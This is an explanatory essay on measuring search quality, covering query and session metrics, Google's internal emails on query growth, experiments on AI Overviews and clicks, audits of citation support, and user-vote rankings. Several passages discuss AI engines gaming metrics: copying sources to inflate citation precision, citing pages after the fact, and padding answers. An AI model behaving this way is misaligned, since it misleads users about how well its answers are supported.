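A hypothetical example shows how total queries can mislead. With good results, the average user has 2.00 sessions a month and makes 2.0 queries in each, for a total of 4.00. With poor results, the average user has 1.96 sessions of 2.3 queries, for a total of about 4.51. Queries are 12.7 percent higher, although sessions are 2 percent lower. If sessions kept falling by 2 percent a month and queries per session stayed at 2.3, the poor version would get more queries than the good one for six months and fewer in the seventh. A test lasting a few weeks would end while the poor version was still getting more queries.

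Sessions per user can increase when a search fails, since someone who can't find a ferry timetable and tries again an hour later has produced two sessions. The measure also relies on dissatisfied people going elsewhere, which they may not do if their browser or phone comes with one search engine and they never change it. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to stay away until she learns that it is false. Sessions per user is therefore evidence of satisfaction, and it reflects correctness only to the extent that users discover mistakes.

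### The cost of a better measure

A measure is sensitive if it moves clearly when the product changes, and valid if its movements reflect the product's quality. Sessions per user is more valid than queries per user, but it is much less sensitive, because people's habits change slowly and differ a lot from person to person.

By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16σ²/δ² users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ in a measure with standard deviation σ. Suppose, in the example above, that the standard deviation is 6 for queries per user and 3 for sessions per user. The test would then need about 2,200 users per group to detect the rise of 0.51 queries and 90,000 to detect the fall of 0.04 sessions. With 10,000 users per group, the rise in queries would be about six times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. The fall in sessions would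 be about as large as its standard error, so the team would probably report that sessions had not changed.

Most changes to a search engine have much smaller effects than this bug. Detecting an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many users, so the sessions test would need nine million users in each group.

Running a test for longer often makes the estimate more precise, because more users arrive. However, Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the uncertainty about the percentage effect does not shrink with time. This could happen with sessions per user. The width of the confidence interval is proportional to (σ/μ)/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation, μ is the average and *n* is the number of users. Over time, regular users accumulate sessions, while many of the people who arrive late are occasional users with only one. If this doubles σ/μ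 while *n* quadruples, the interval stays the same width.

A team that has to decide within two weeks will be tempted to use a metric that changes in that time, such as clicks or queries per session. The choice of metric can determine which version the team releases. Suppose a new version shows ferry times at the top of the results page. Users click less and make fewer queries, and sessions per user shows no detectable change. Even if both do their statistics correctly, a team that wants more clicks will reject this version, while a team that wants fewer queries per session will release it.

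Sensitive measures can also react to things that have nothing to do with users. In another of Microsoft's tests, engineers added code that ran whenever somebody clicked on a search result. It slowed the page slightly, yet clicks appeared to go up. Kohavi and colleagues give background that suggests why. Many sites record a click by having the browser send a small request to a server as the user leaves the page, and some of these requests get lost if the browser moves on too quickly. A short delay lets more of them arrive, so recorded clicks can rise even when users aren't clicking more.

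### Query growth at Google

Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2023), who were among the Google executives responsible for Search, argued about the same conflict in emails that became public as a trial exhibit in the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. In February 2019 the company was about to adopt a goal of increasing commercial queries, roughly those from people who may want to buy something, by 2 percent that year, and the executives discussed whether they could accept it.

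Shashi Thakur compared Search to a shopping mall, in which each store is a user's "journey" (close to what Kohavi and colleagues call a task), each product the visitor looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. Google wanted people to come back often, but it also wanted efficient visits, which may involve looking at fewer products. He concluded that "we cannot finely optimize for queries unless we abandon work on efficient journeys". In the long run he expected efficient journeys to bring people back and queries to grow.

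Nick Fox suggested that the team could keep the goal by counting changes that increased queries, provided they were reasonable and looked good on other metrics, and not counting efficiency improvements against it. Thakur objected that the two kinds of change work against each other in the same product and on the same user. His objection seems right about incentives. Under Fox's accounting, an engineer who saves every user a query earns no credit towards the goal, while one who brings people back to an old shopping task does, even if the first change helps users more.

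Thakur preferred to count journeys per daily active user, a new metric still in development. It closely resembles the tasks per user that Kohavi and colleagues would have liked to use at Bing. Thakur also described the sensitivity problem from a manager's point of view. When the finance team wanted a few million more daily users in Germany and the United States, he replied that the search team had "no knob to tune" that would produce a precise number. The team's projects instead optimised for metrics that correlate with daily users.

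The pressure to increase queries came from concern about revenue. On 5 February 2019, Jerry Dischler declared a "code yellow", an internal alarm, for search revenue. In his message, which appears in an exhibit of emails by Fisher and Dischler, he listed query growth "significantly behind forecast" as the first of three causes. The alarm would end once the numbers had met the forecast for at least a week and the team believed it was on track for its launch targets. A week is far too short to see whether people come to like the product less, though it is long enough to see them make more queries.

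By May, executives were discussing which opportunities would "get us the queries back", according to an exhibit published by the Department of Justice (2023). One proposed choosing those that would reach the target with the least negative impact. Anil Sabharwal, another executive, asked how much harm to user experience and the team's motivation, and how much risk to long-term retention, was acceptable.

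These emails are good evidence that managers at Google knew that more queries could mean a less efficient product, and that they were under pressure to get more queries anyway. The emails do not establish that Google later released a worse version to increase queries, which one would need to show before calling it specification gaming. Some executives also resisted the pressure. Benedict Gomes thought it was fine to aspire to query growth, but wrote that he was "getting concerned that growth is all we are thinking about".

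### Searches that end without a click

When search results were a list of links, a search without a click was often a failure, although a snippet could sometimes answer the question. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro that found as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website.

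Search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for cases in which the user leaves without clicking because the results page has already met her need. A written answer is supposed to have this effect. The difficulty is that a satisfied user, a user who has given up and a user who believes a falsehood can all leave the same trace in the log. In the ferry example, each of them makes one query and closes the browser:

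| What happened | Clicks | Her rating, if asked | Does she use the engine again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads that the ferry runs on Sundays, and catches it | 0 | High | Probably |
| She reads that there is no Sunday service, believes it, and stays at home | 0 | High | Probably, unless she hears about the boat |
| She finds nothing helpful and gives up | 0 | Low | Less likely |

More detailed logs are of limited help. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) sorts what people did after a search into five categories, including clicking on a search result, searching again and ending the browsing session, defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds. All three women in the table would be counted as ending the session. About 18 percent of the searches in the study produced an AI Overview, and people who saw one were less likely to click on links to other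 websites. They very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the overview, so few of them can have checked it against those pages. The data are observational, and the paper makes no causal claims. Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of query, and people may click less after those queries anyway.

A company can also ask its users. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) tries to infer satisfaction with AI Overviews from behaviour, such as clicks and which part of the page was on the screen. To check these inferences, the researchers asked the people who had made the searches to rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale. In one dataset, participants rated the overview after each query, and in another, a search company showed its users a small questionnaire under the overview. This should help to separate the woman who gave up from the other two, but it can't separate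 those two from each other, because both were satisfied and the researchers treat the user's rating as the truth.

### An experiment that removed AI Overviews

The best evidence on how AI Overviews affect clicks comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and had them install a Chrome extension on their computers. The extension randomly assigned the 1,065 participants to three groups. A control group of 396 used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode for all their searches.

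Agarwal and Sen then recorded up to two weeks of browsing for each person. The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42 percent of these triggered an overview or would have done so without the extension. The other searches serve as a check, because the extension did not change them.

| Average per search | Control group | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an overview** | | |
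| Clicks to outside websites, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, excluding ads | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Share with no such click | 50% | 47% |

In searches where they appeared, the overviews therefore reduced clicks to outside websites by about 38 percent and raised the share of searches without a click by about 33 percent. The small differences in the other searches could be due to chance. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen report that the two effects are 39.8 and 34.5 percent in a revised version of the paper.

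Nearly all of the drop in clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page. For those searches, clicks were 0.32 per search with the overview and 0.60 without it, while overviews further down made no difference. Google decides where to put the overview, though, so searches with it at the top may differ in other ways from searches with it further down.

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was, and how easy it was to find. The two groups gave nearly identical answers. This makes it unlikely that most of the additional searches without a click came from people giving up, since those people would probably have been less satisfied. More likely, people read the overview and felt they had their answer. The survey didn't measure whether that answer was correct, and AI Overviews are sometimes wrong.

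Agarwal and Sen conclude that the overviews take traffic from publishers without a measurable improvement for users. The evidence for the lost traffic is stronger than the evidence for the lack of improvement. The survey asked for a general impression of two weeks of searching, and more than half of the searches were the same in both groups. Over 95 percent of participants either noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. Someone who saves ten seconds because an overview answered her question about ferry times may be better off and still give Google the same four out of five. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and overviews may help more on phones, where typing and opening several pages is more of a nuisance.

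The AI Mode group also clicked less, averaging 0.36 clicks per search across all queries, compared with 0.52 in the control group. But its members were clearly less satisfied with Google. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the change, so those who answered the survey were probably the more tolerant ones. Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison as exploratory for that reason. People may also dislike having a new interface forced on them for every search. Still, clicks were lower with AI Overviews and lower still in AI Mode, while satisfaction was unchanged with AI Overviews and worse in AI Mode, so a company that looked only at clicks could not have detected the difference in satisfaction.

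### Google's claims about usage and click quality

According to Xu and colleagues, Google says that more than 2 billion people encounter AI Overviews, a figure that dates from July 2025 and has grown since. This figure measures how many people Google shows them to. The overviews appear by default, so people who never asked for one count the same as people who find them helpful. Xu and colleagues also report that AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. That expansion would produce a very large number of users whatever people thought of the answers.

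If people searched more when they had AI Overviews, that would be a better sign of approval. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference, but their estimate is imprecise. The control group averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and people without overviews made about 5 fewer, with a standard error of 8.6. The data are compatible with anything from about 22 fewer searches without overviews to 12 more, so a 10 percent increase or decrease due to the overviews could easily have gone undetected. The trial was registered as *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* with a planned sample of about 1,500 participants, which would have narrowed the range somewhat. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret after the Bing bug, unless it came from more sessions rather than more queries per session.

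Google has also claimed that the overviews send websites higher-quality traffic, meaning that the people who do click are more interested in what they find. Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how often people left a site almost immediately and how long they spent there. In their later summary, they report no difference between the groups on either measure. Google may define quality differently or see an effect in its much larger data, but this result counts against the claim.

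The claim could also be true without benefiting publishers. Suppose that without overviews, 100 searches lead to 61 clicks, of which 41 are long visits and 20 are quick exits. With overviews, they lead to 38 clicks, of which 30 are long visits and 8 are quick exits. The share of long visits rises from 67 to 79 percent because the overview answers people who only wanted a quick fact, but the number of long visits falls by about a quarter. Click quality is also limited as evidence about users because it leaves out everybody who read the overview and clicked on nothing. In the experiment, 72 percent of searches with an overview led to no click.

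## Citations as a sign of correctness

Most people who read an AI Overview don't open the pages it cites, so they can see that the answer has links but not whether the linked pages agree with it. Several groups of researchers have checked the cited pages, by hand or with software, and counted how many of an answer's statements the pages support. How well this support indicates that the answer is correct is a separate question.

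### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) define the two main measures exactly in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They split an answer into sentences and drop any that make no claim about the outside world, such as a question to the user. They keep the rest, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Citation recall is the share of the remaining sentences that their citations, taken together, fully support.

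Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, with a special rule for those that support only part of it:

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their sentence. *P* is the number that partly support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

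Suppose an engine answers the question about the Sunday ferry in four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry to Carrick Holm runs on Sundays. | The operator's timetable | Full |
| It leaves at ten and comes back at four. | A harbour notice with the departure time, and a visitor guide with the return time | Half from each page, full from both together |
| Passengers have to book. | A page of car fares | None |
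| The crossing takes forty minutes. | None | None |

The citations support two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 50 percent. Three of the four citations count towards precision, because the timetable supports one whole sentence and the harbour notice and visitor guide each support half of another. Precision is therefore 75 percent. Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures by taking their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 60 percent.

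Reporting both measures makes sense because either one is easy to raise alone. An engine that cited hundreds of pages for every sentence would probably have high recall but very low precision, while one that put a single good link in a long answer would have perfect precision but very low recall.

Oddly, the rule for partial support can lower precision when a source improves. If the harbour notice gave both times, the visitor guide would stop counting, and precision would fall to 50 percent.

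An engine can also raise both recall and precision by padding its answer. If it adds the sentence "Carrick Holm is an island" and links it to an encyclopedia, recall rises to 60 percent and precision to 80 percent, but the user learns nothing new. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a real answer with this flaw. A user had asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the only part the user had asked about.

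Liu and colleagues measure whether a reader can check a statement, and leave the reader to decide whether to believe it. They are clear that neither measure depends on whether the ferry runs.

### Four engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Others came from a Reddit forum, and the researchers submitted these within five minutes of their appearing there, so that the engines couldn't find the original thread. Thirty-four paid annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, on a scale from one to five, and then checked its citations against the cited pages. Three people separately judged each answer in a sample of 250, and any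 two of these judges agreed more than 82 percent of the time.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived utility | Similarity to cited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 | 31.3 |

Recall, the share of sentences fully supported by citations, averaged only about 50 percent, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence next to them. YouChat, which often cited nothing, accounts for much of the low recall. The other three engines averaged 65 percent. Recall also depended on the question, averaging 66 percent for Google searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph and 44 percent for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines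 write an answer even when they retrieve no page that answers the question.

These products have changed so much since 2023 that the percentages are of little use for judging search today, but the relation between citations and perceived utility is still of interest. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest utility rating, while YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest rating. Across the engines, utility correlated at −0.96 with precision and −0.53 with recall. The annotators rated utility before they saw the citations, so the links can't have affected the ratings.

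These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The averages in the table reproduce both, so each seems to rest on only four data points, and the highest and lowest utility ratings are just 0.28 apart. The correlation with recall is negative only because of YouChat. Among the other three engines, those with higher recall also had higher utility. The correlation with precision stays strongly negative even without YouChat.

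### How copying can produce precise citations

Liu and colleagues think that copying explains the inverse relation. The last column of the table is a BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a statement shares with the passage that supports it. When an engine copies a sentence from a page and cites that page, the citation almost certainly supports the sentence. But an engine that copies can only write what some page already contains, which may not be what the user asked about. An engine that writes more freely can address the question directly, but it may have no page to cite.

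One of the essay questions was whether cooperation or competition is the driving force in the evolution of society. Bing Chat closely copied sentences from two pages about biological evolution. Its citations supported everything it wrote, but the answer was about the wrong subject. YouChat wrote a relevant paragraph about society but included no citations.

Across the four engines, those that copied more tended to have higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80. The fit is loose, since Perplexity copied the least and had the second-highest precision. Liu and colleagues don't think an engine's fluency and usefulness must conflict with reliable citation.

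A company that trained or selected an engine for citation precision could easily end up with one that copies its sources, which would be specification gaming. The audit doesn't show that this happened at Microsoft, because it doesn't cover which metrics the company was trying to raise.

### AI Overviews on trending searches

The audit by Xu and colleagues is much larger and more recent. Over 40 days from 13 March 2026, they submitted 55,393 queries from Google's lists of trending searches, and 7,583 of these produced an AI Overview. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into single factual claims and compare 98,020 of these claims with the text of the pages that the overview cited.

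| What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| A vaguer version of it | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Contradictory information | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Information that contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the cited text describes a flyby) | 2.7% |
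| Nothing about it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The cited pages conflicted with 4.1 percent of the claims and did not address another 7.0 percent, a total of 11.0 percent after rounding. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so a small share of unsupported claims is enough to affect most overviews. Only 41.9 percent of overviews had support for every claim.

Xu and colleagues had two people check each stage of this process. The software had extracted 1,379 claims from 100 overviews. Only 24 of these were faulty, but it had missed 273 facts. The two people then reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each row of the table, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too generous. This is a good result, but 20 verdicts per row is a small sample. Even if all 20 were correct, the true error rate for that row could be as high as about 14 percent.

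The software also lacked some of the evidence it needed to check the claims. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, so a claim from a video could look unsupported. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of doubtful claims would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. Some pages also changed before the researchers read them. Only 48 percent of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because many were weather forecasts, which the cited sites constantly update.

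For these reasons, WashU (2026), the university's summary of the research, describes 11 percent as an upper limit. That is reasonable as far as missing pages are concerned, but other choices favoured Google. The model counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link next to the claim led to a different page. The 89 percent of claims counted as supported therefore reflects a more lenient standard than citation recall as Liu and colleagues define it.

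### Credible pages and supported claims

Readers might expect an engine that cites more credible sites to make better-supported claims. Xu and colleagues scored each site's credibility from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, while the first-page results for the same searches averaged 0.61. Half of the first-page links went to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14 percent of the citations.

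This advantage depends on which search results the cited sites are compared with. The top three results were slightly more credible than the cited sites, averaging 0.753 against 0.736, and people probably look at the top results most. The index covered only 60 percent of the citations.

Xu and colleagues report that a source's credibility and the support for claims were largely independent. The credibility score describes how reliable a site usually is, but a reliable site can still have no page that contains the claim in question. For example, the ferry operator's site is an excellent source on ferries, but a link to its car fares does not support a sentence about booking. Better sources alone would therefore not fix unsupported claims.

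Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) compared how well citations supported Google's overviews with how accurate the overviews were, which is closer to what a reader wants to know. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 health questions to Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with scoring guides written by physicians. Nearly all produced an overview. After correcting for errors in their grading software, they estimate that the cited page supported 56.7 percent of the statements with a citation. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the overviews against the physicians' guides and gave them 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy. The overviews' accuracy was unrelated to how well their citations supported them.

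In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. About 9 percent of the overviews had no citations, and this share was higher for the riskiest questions (17.6 percent) than for the least risky (6.4 percent).

I would not quite conclude from this evidence that well-supported health overviews are no more likely to be accurate than badly supported ones. Both scores contain errors, which make a real relation harder to detect. They also cover different parts of the answer, since the physicians' guides describe what a good reply should contain and the support score covers every cited statement. An overview can therefore get the important advice right but have bad citations for minor details.

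### Oumi's audit for the New York Times

The most widely reported audit came from Oumi, an AI company that the New York Times asked to examine AI Overviews. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is the company's own account. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Its software searched Google for each question, took a screenshot of the overview, and collected the cited passages. Oumi then used GPT-5 to grade whether the overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, its own model for detecting unsupported claims, to check each claim against the cited passages.

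Oumi could do the full analysis for 1,609 overviews from early 2026, when the product ran on Gemini 3. About 91 percent gave the correct answer, but only 39 percent did so with every claim supported. The other correct overviews, 52 percent of the total, included at least one unsupported claim, though not necessarily the answer itself. For example, an overview could give the right year for a museum's opening, with a good citation, and add an unsupported remark about the architect.

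Of the 4,876 claims, 67 percent had support. In overviews with a correct answer, about 68 percent of claims had support, compared with about half in overviews with a wrong answer. About 94 percent of supported claims came from overviews that answered correctly, but so did about 88 percent of unsupported claims. Support was therefore a weak sign of correctness on these questions, because most answers were correct whether or not their claims had support.

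Oumi also compared Gemini 3 with Gemini 2, which Google had used in late 2025. It could collect complete evidence at both times for only 158 queries:

| Result on the 158 matched queries | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| **Correct answers that contain an unsupported claim, as a share of all correct answers** | **42%** | **60%** |

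Correctness rose from 89 to 94 percent, while the share of answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent.

Newspapers described these figures slightly wrongly. The New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald, said that correct answers were "ungrounded" 37 percent of the time in October and 56 percent in February. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* also presents the figures as shares of correct answers. In Oumi's diagram, however, they are shares of all 158 queries, including those with wrong answers. As shares of correct answers, they are 42 percent (37/89) and 60 percent (56/94), as in the last row of the table. The mistake made Google look slightly better than it should have, but the increase is about the same size either way. The newspapers' broader statement that more than half of the correct answers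 were ungrounded is also true of the larger sample, where the share is 57 percent.

With 158 queries, the 14-point fall in fully supported correct answers has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, if one treats the two rounds as separate samples. The fall is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger. The 5-point rise in correctness could be due to chance in this sample, though the newspapers report a similar rise, from 85 to 91 percent, for all 4,326 searches.

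### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and that its questions are not what people search for. Webb replied that Google prefers its own corrected version of the benchmark, which has about a quarter of the questions, and that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points.

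That reply deals fairly well with the errors in the answer key, which affect only the figures for correctness. If the benchmark has the wrong opening year for a museum, GPT-5 may mark a correct overview as wrong, but that doesn't affect whether the cited page supports the overview's claim. The objection about unrepresentative questions is stronger. People ask Google about the weather and their football team far more often than about obscure facts, and we can't tell from Oumi's figures how often the overviews for these everyday questions are correct or supported.

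Readers of the article also asked how one AI system can check another. Webb answers that every measurement has some error and that Oumi estimated its graders' error rates by hand. Oumi checked HallOumi on a small sample of 25 correct overviews and reports no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. The direction of the errors also matters, because a tendency to reject supported claims doesn't average out over thousands of verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues compared the public version of HallOumi with human judgements of 100 statements. HallOumi and the humans disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support where HallOumi had found none. Oumi says that HallOumi++ is more accurate, so its bias may be smaller, but any bias of this kind would make the 39 and 67 percent figures too low.

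Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it built the grader and Webb's post advertises the company's platform for building similar models. That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an independent check of HallOumi++ on these overviews would be stronger evidence than Oumi's own.

### Why one audit finds 67 percent and another 89 percent

Oumi found support for 67 percent of claims in AI Overviews, and Xu and colleagues found it for 89 percent, only a month or two later. The audits differ in several ways:

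| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches | Long health questions |
| Text the grader could use | The passages that the links point to | All the collected pages that the overview cites | The pages cited for the statement |
| Grader | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Supported | 67% of claims | 89% of claims | 57% of cited statements |

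The result probably depends a good deal on which text the grader checks. A link in an AI Overview often leads to a particular passage of a page. Suppose the link about the Sunday ferry leads to the line "Sundays: depart 10:00, return 16:00", and the rule about booking is at the bottom of the same page. A grader will accept the overview's sentence about booking if it reads the whole page, but not if it sees only the passage. The narrower test suits a reader who glances at the passage, and the broader one suits a reader willing to search the page. Neither test shows what the model had read, because Google doesn't publish that. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside the passages, or sources the overview doesn't list.

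Answers to Oumi's questions are also harder to support with sources than answers to most trending searches. Many news sites will have reported who won an Oscar last night, but only one or two pages may mention the year a small museum opened. Oumi then kept only the overviews whose citations all led to passages it could find, and those overviews may not be typical.

Two audits of health answers show how large the combined effect of such differences can be. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for 56.7 percent of cited health statements. Google may have changed the product between April and September, but the audits also had little in common except the subject. Xu and colleagues checked only 74 health overviews, from trending searches, and accepted support from any cited page. Agnoli and colleagues used long, often complicated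 questions from patients and a grader that tends to be too strict. Nobody has changed one of these factors at a time, so it isn't known how much of the difference each one explains.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

A cited page may fully support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on what the model wrote.

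Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" to show that a citation can support an answer without being its source. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a page that supports this. If it took the answer from the page, the citation is faithful. But it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a page to match, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and link in both cases. Sometimes the search for a matching page is so shallow that the model cites one about Berlin's nightlife, which doesn't support the answer.

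In one paper's experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, which is a maximum and not an average for commercial search engines. The paper also notes that some systems write the answer first and look for sources in a separate step, which makes the citations unfaithful by design.

Faithfulness hardly matters to someone who only wants to check one answer. If the operator's current timetable lists a Sunday sailing, the reader has good evidence that the ferry runs, wherever the model got the answer. An unfaithful citation might even be slightly better evidence, because the model reached the same answer without using the page, unless it originally learned the fact there.

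Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the engine will do next. Suppose the operator cancels the Sunday sailing and updates its site. An engine that relies on the page will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may keep saying that the ferry runs and cite an old blog post that agrees. Both engines could have had perfect citation recall before the change, so the score would not have shown which one would fail.

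None of the audits of AI Overviews tested faithfulness. Testing it requires changing or removing a retrieved page and seeing whether the answer changes, which outsiders can't easily do with Google's system.

### Possible causes of the fall in support

All of these audits found citations that didn't support the claims they were attached to. The Oumi audit also found that most of the correct answers contained an unsupported claim. Most of the audits describe a product at only one point in time, so they can't show what caused these problems. The comparison of Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 comes closest, but its results have several possible explanations.

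Gemini 3 may write more from its internal knowledge and add links that loosely match the text, which would make its answers correct more often but supported by the linked pages less often. Training could have encouraged this if it rewarded correct answers more than supported ones, but Google hasn't published enough about the training to tell.

The overviews may also have become longer. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others, an overview with three claims has a 51 percent chance of being fully supported (0.8³), and one with four has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). One extra claim per overview could therefore explain most of a fall like the one Oumi found, even if the model had become no worse at supporting its claims.

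Google may have changed the software that chooses the linked passages. If the new passages were shorter, Oumi's grader would find less support in them, even if the overviews and the cited pages had not changed.

Finally, the overview for a single query varies a great deal from day to day. When Xu and colleagues compared successive overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.06 percent of the pairs had identical text, and the cited pages mostly differed. So some of the differences between Oumi's two rounds would probably have appeared even if the model had not changed.

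Oumi found that correctness rose while citation support fell, which also doesn't fit a simple account of citation gaming. If Google had optimised a citation score at the expense of correctness, we would expect support to rise while correctness stayed the same or fell. Google could test the other explanations by giving both models the same retrieved pages, limiting them to the same number of claims, and using the same software to add the links.

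## User votes as a measure and as a training signal

Somebody has to read the cited page to check a citation. Asking a user which of two side-by-side answers to her question she prefers takes much less work. Her vote measures perceived utility, which is how useful the answers seem to her. Companies use these votes, and simpler reactions such as a thumbs-up, to compare and train their models.

### How votes become a score

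An engine that wins 70 percent of its votes may be very good, or it may have faced weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, allows for this. It gives every engine a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

If the strengths are equal, each engine has a 50 percent chance of winning the vote. A lead of 1 raises the stronger engine's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent.

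To estimate the strengths, one finds the values that make the actual votes most probable. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, shows that this is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Voting sites usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time.

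The Bradley-Terry model gives each search engine a single score, so it can't represent an engine that does unusually well or badly against particular opponents. In early votes on search engines, Arena, which now runs the voting site, found that an OpenAI model that knew the user's country won 58 percent of its contests with the same model without that information, but ranked below it overall. This may be chance, but it could also happen if the two versions did differently against other opponents.

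### Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected such votes for generative search on a site where a user types a question, two anonymous models search the web and answer it, and the user can vote for one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, it gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. By late January 2026, the site listed 183,043 votes on 19 models (Arena, 2026).

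Miroyan and colleagues also gave ten of the models 500 questions from SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi used in its audit. Four of the ten show how differently the two measures behave:

| Model (all with web search) | Votes won | Votes won on factual and synthesis questions | Correct on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro (high search setting) | 63.7% | 59.9% | 93.2% |
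| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 42.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3% | 30.3% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro won more than twice as many votes as GPT-4o mini, though their accuracy on short factual questions was the same within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Something besides that accuracy must therefore have influenced the votes. Most of the users' own questions were of other kinds, and Gemini may have answered those much better. Users may also have liked the way its answers looked.

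### Length and irrelevant citations

To find out what voters reward, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ*z*))

Here *z* is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and the coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The paper reports using normalised differences, following the LMSYS method, which divides the difference by the sum, (A − B)/(A + B), and then normalises the result. One unit of *z* is therefore presumably one standard deviation of the relative difference, not a fixed number of words or links. For example, six irrelevant citations against three gives the same relative difference as twenty against ten.

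For irrelevant citations, γ is 0.27. If two answers come from equally strong models and differ only in that one has more irrelevant citations by one standard deviation, that answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.27), or about 57 percent instead of 50. The other coefficients convert in the same way.

| One standard deviation more of | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
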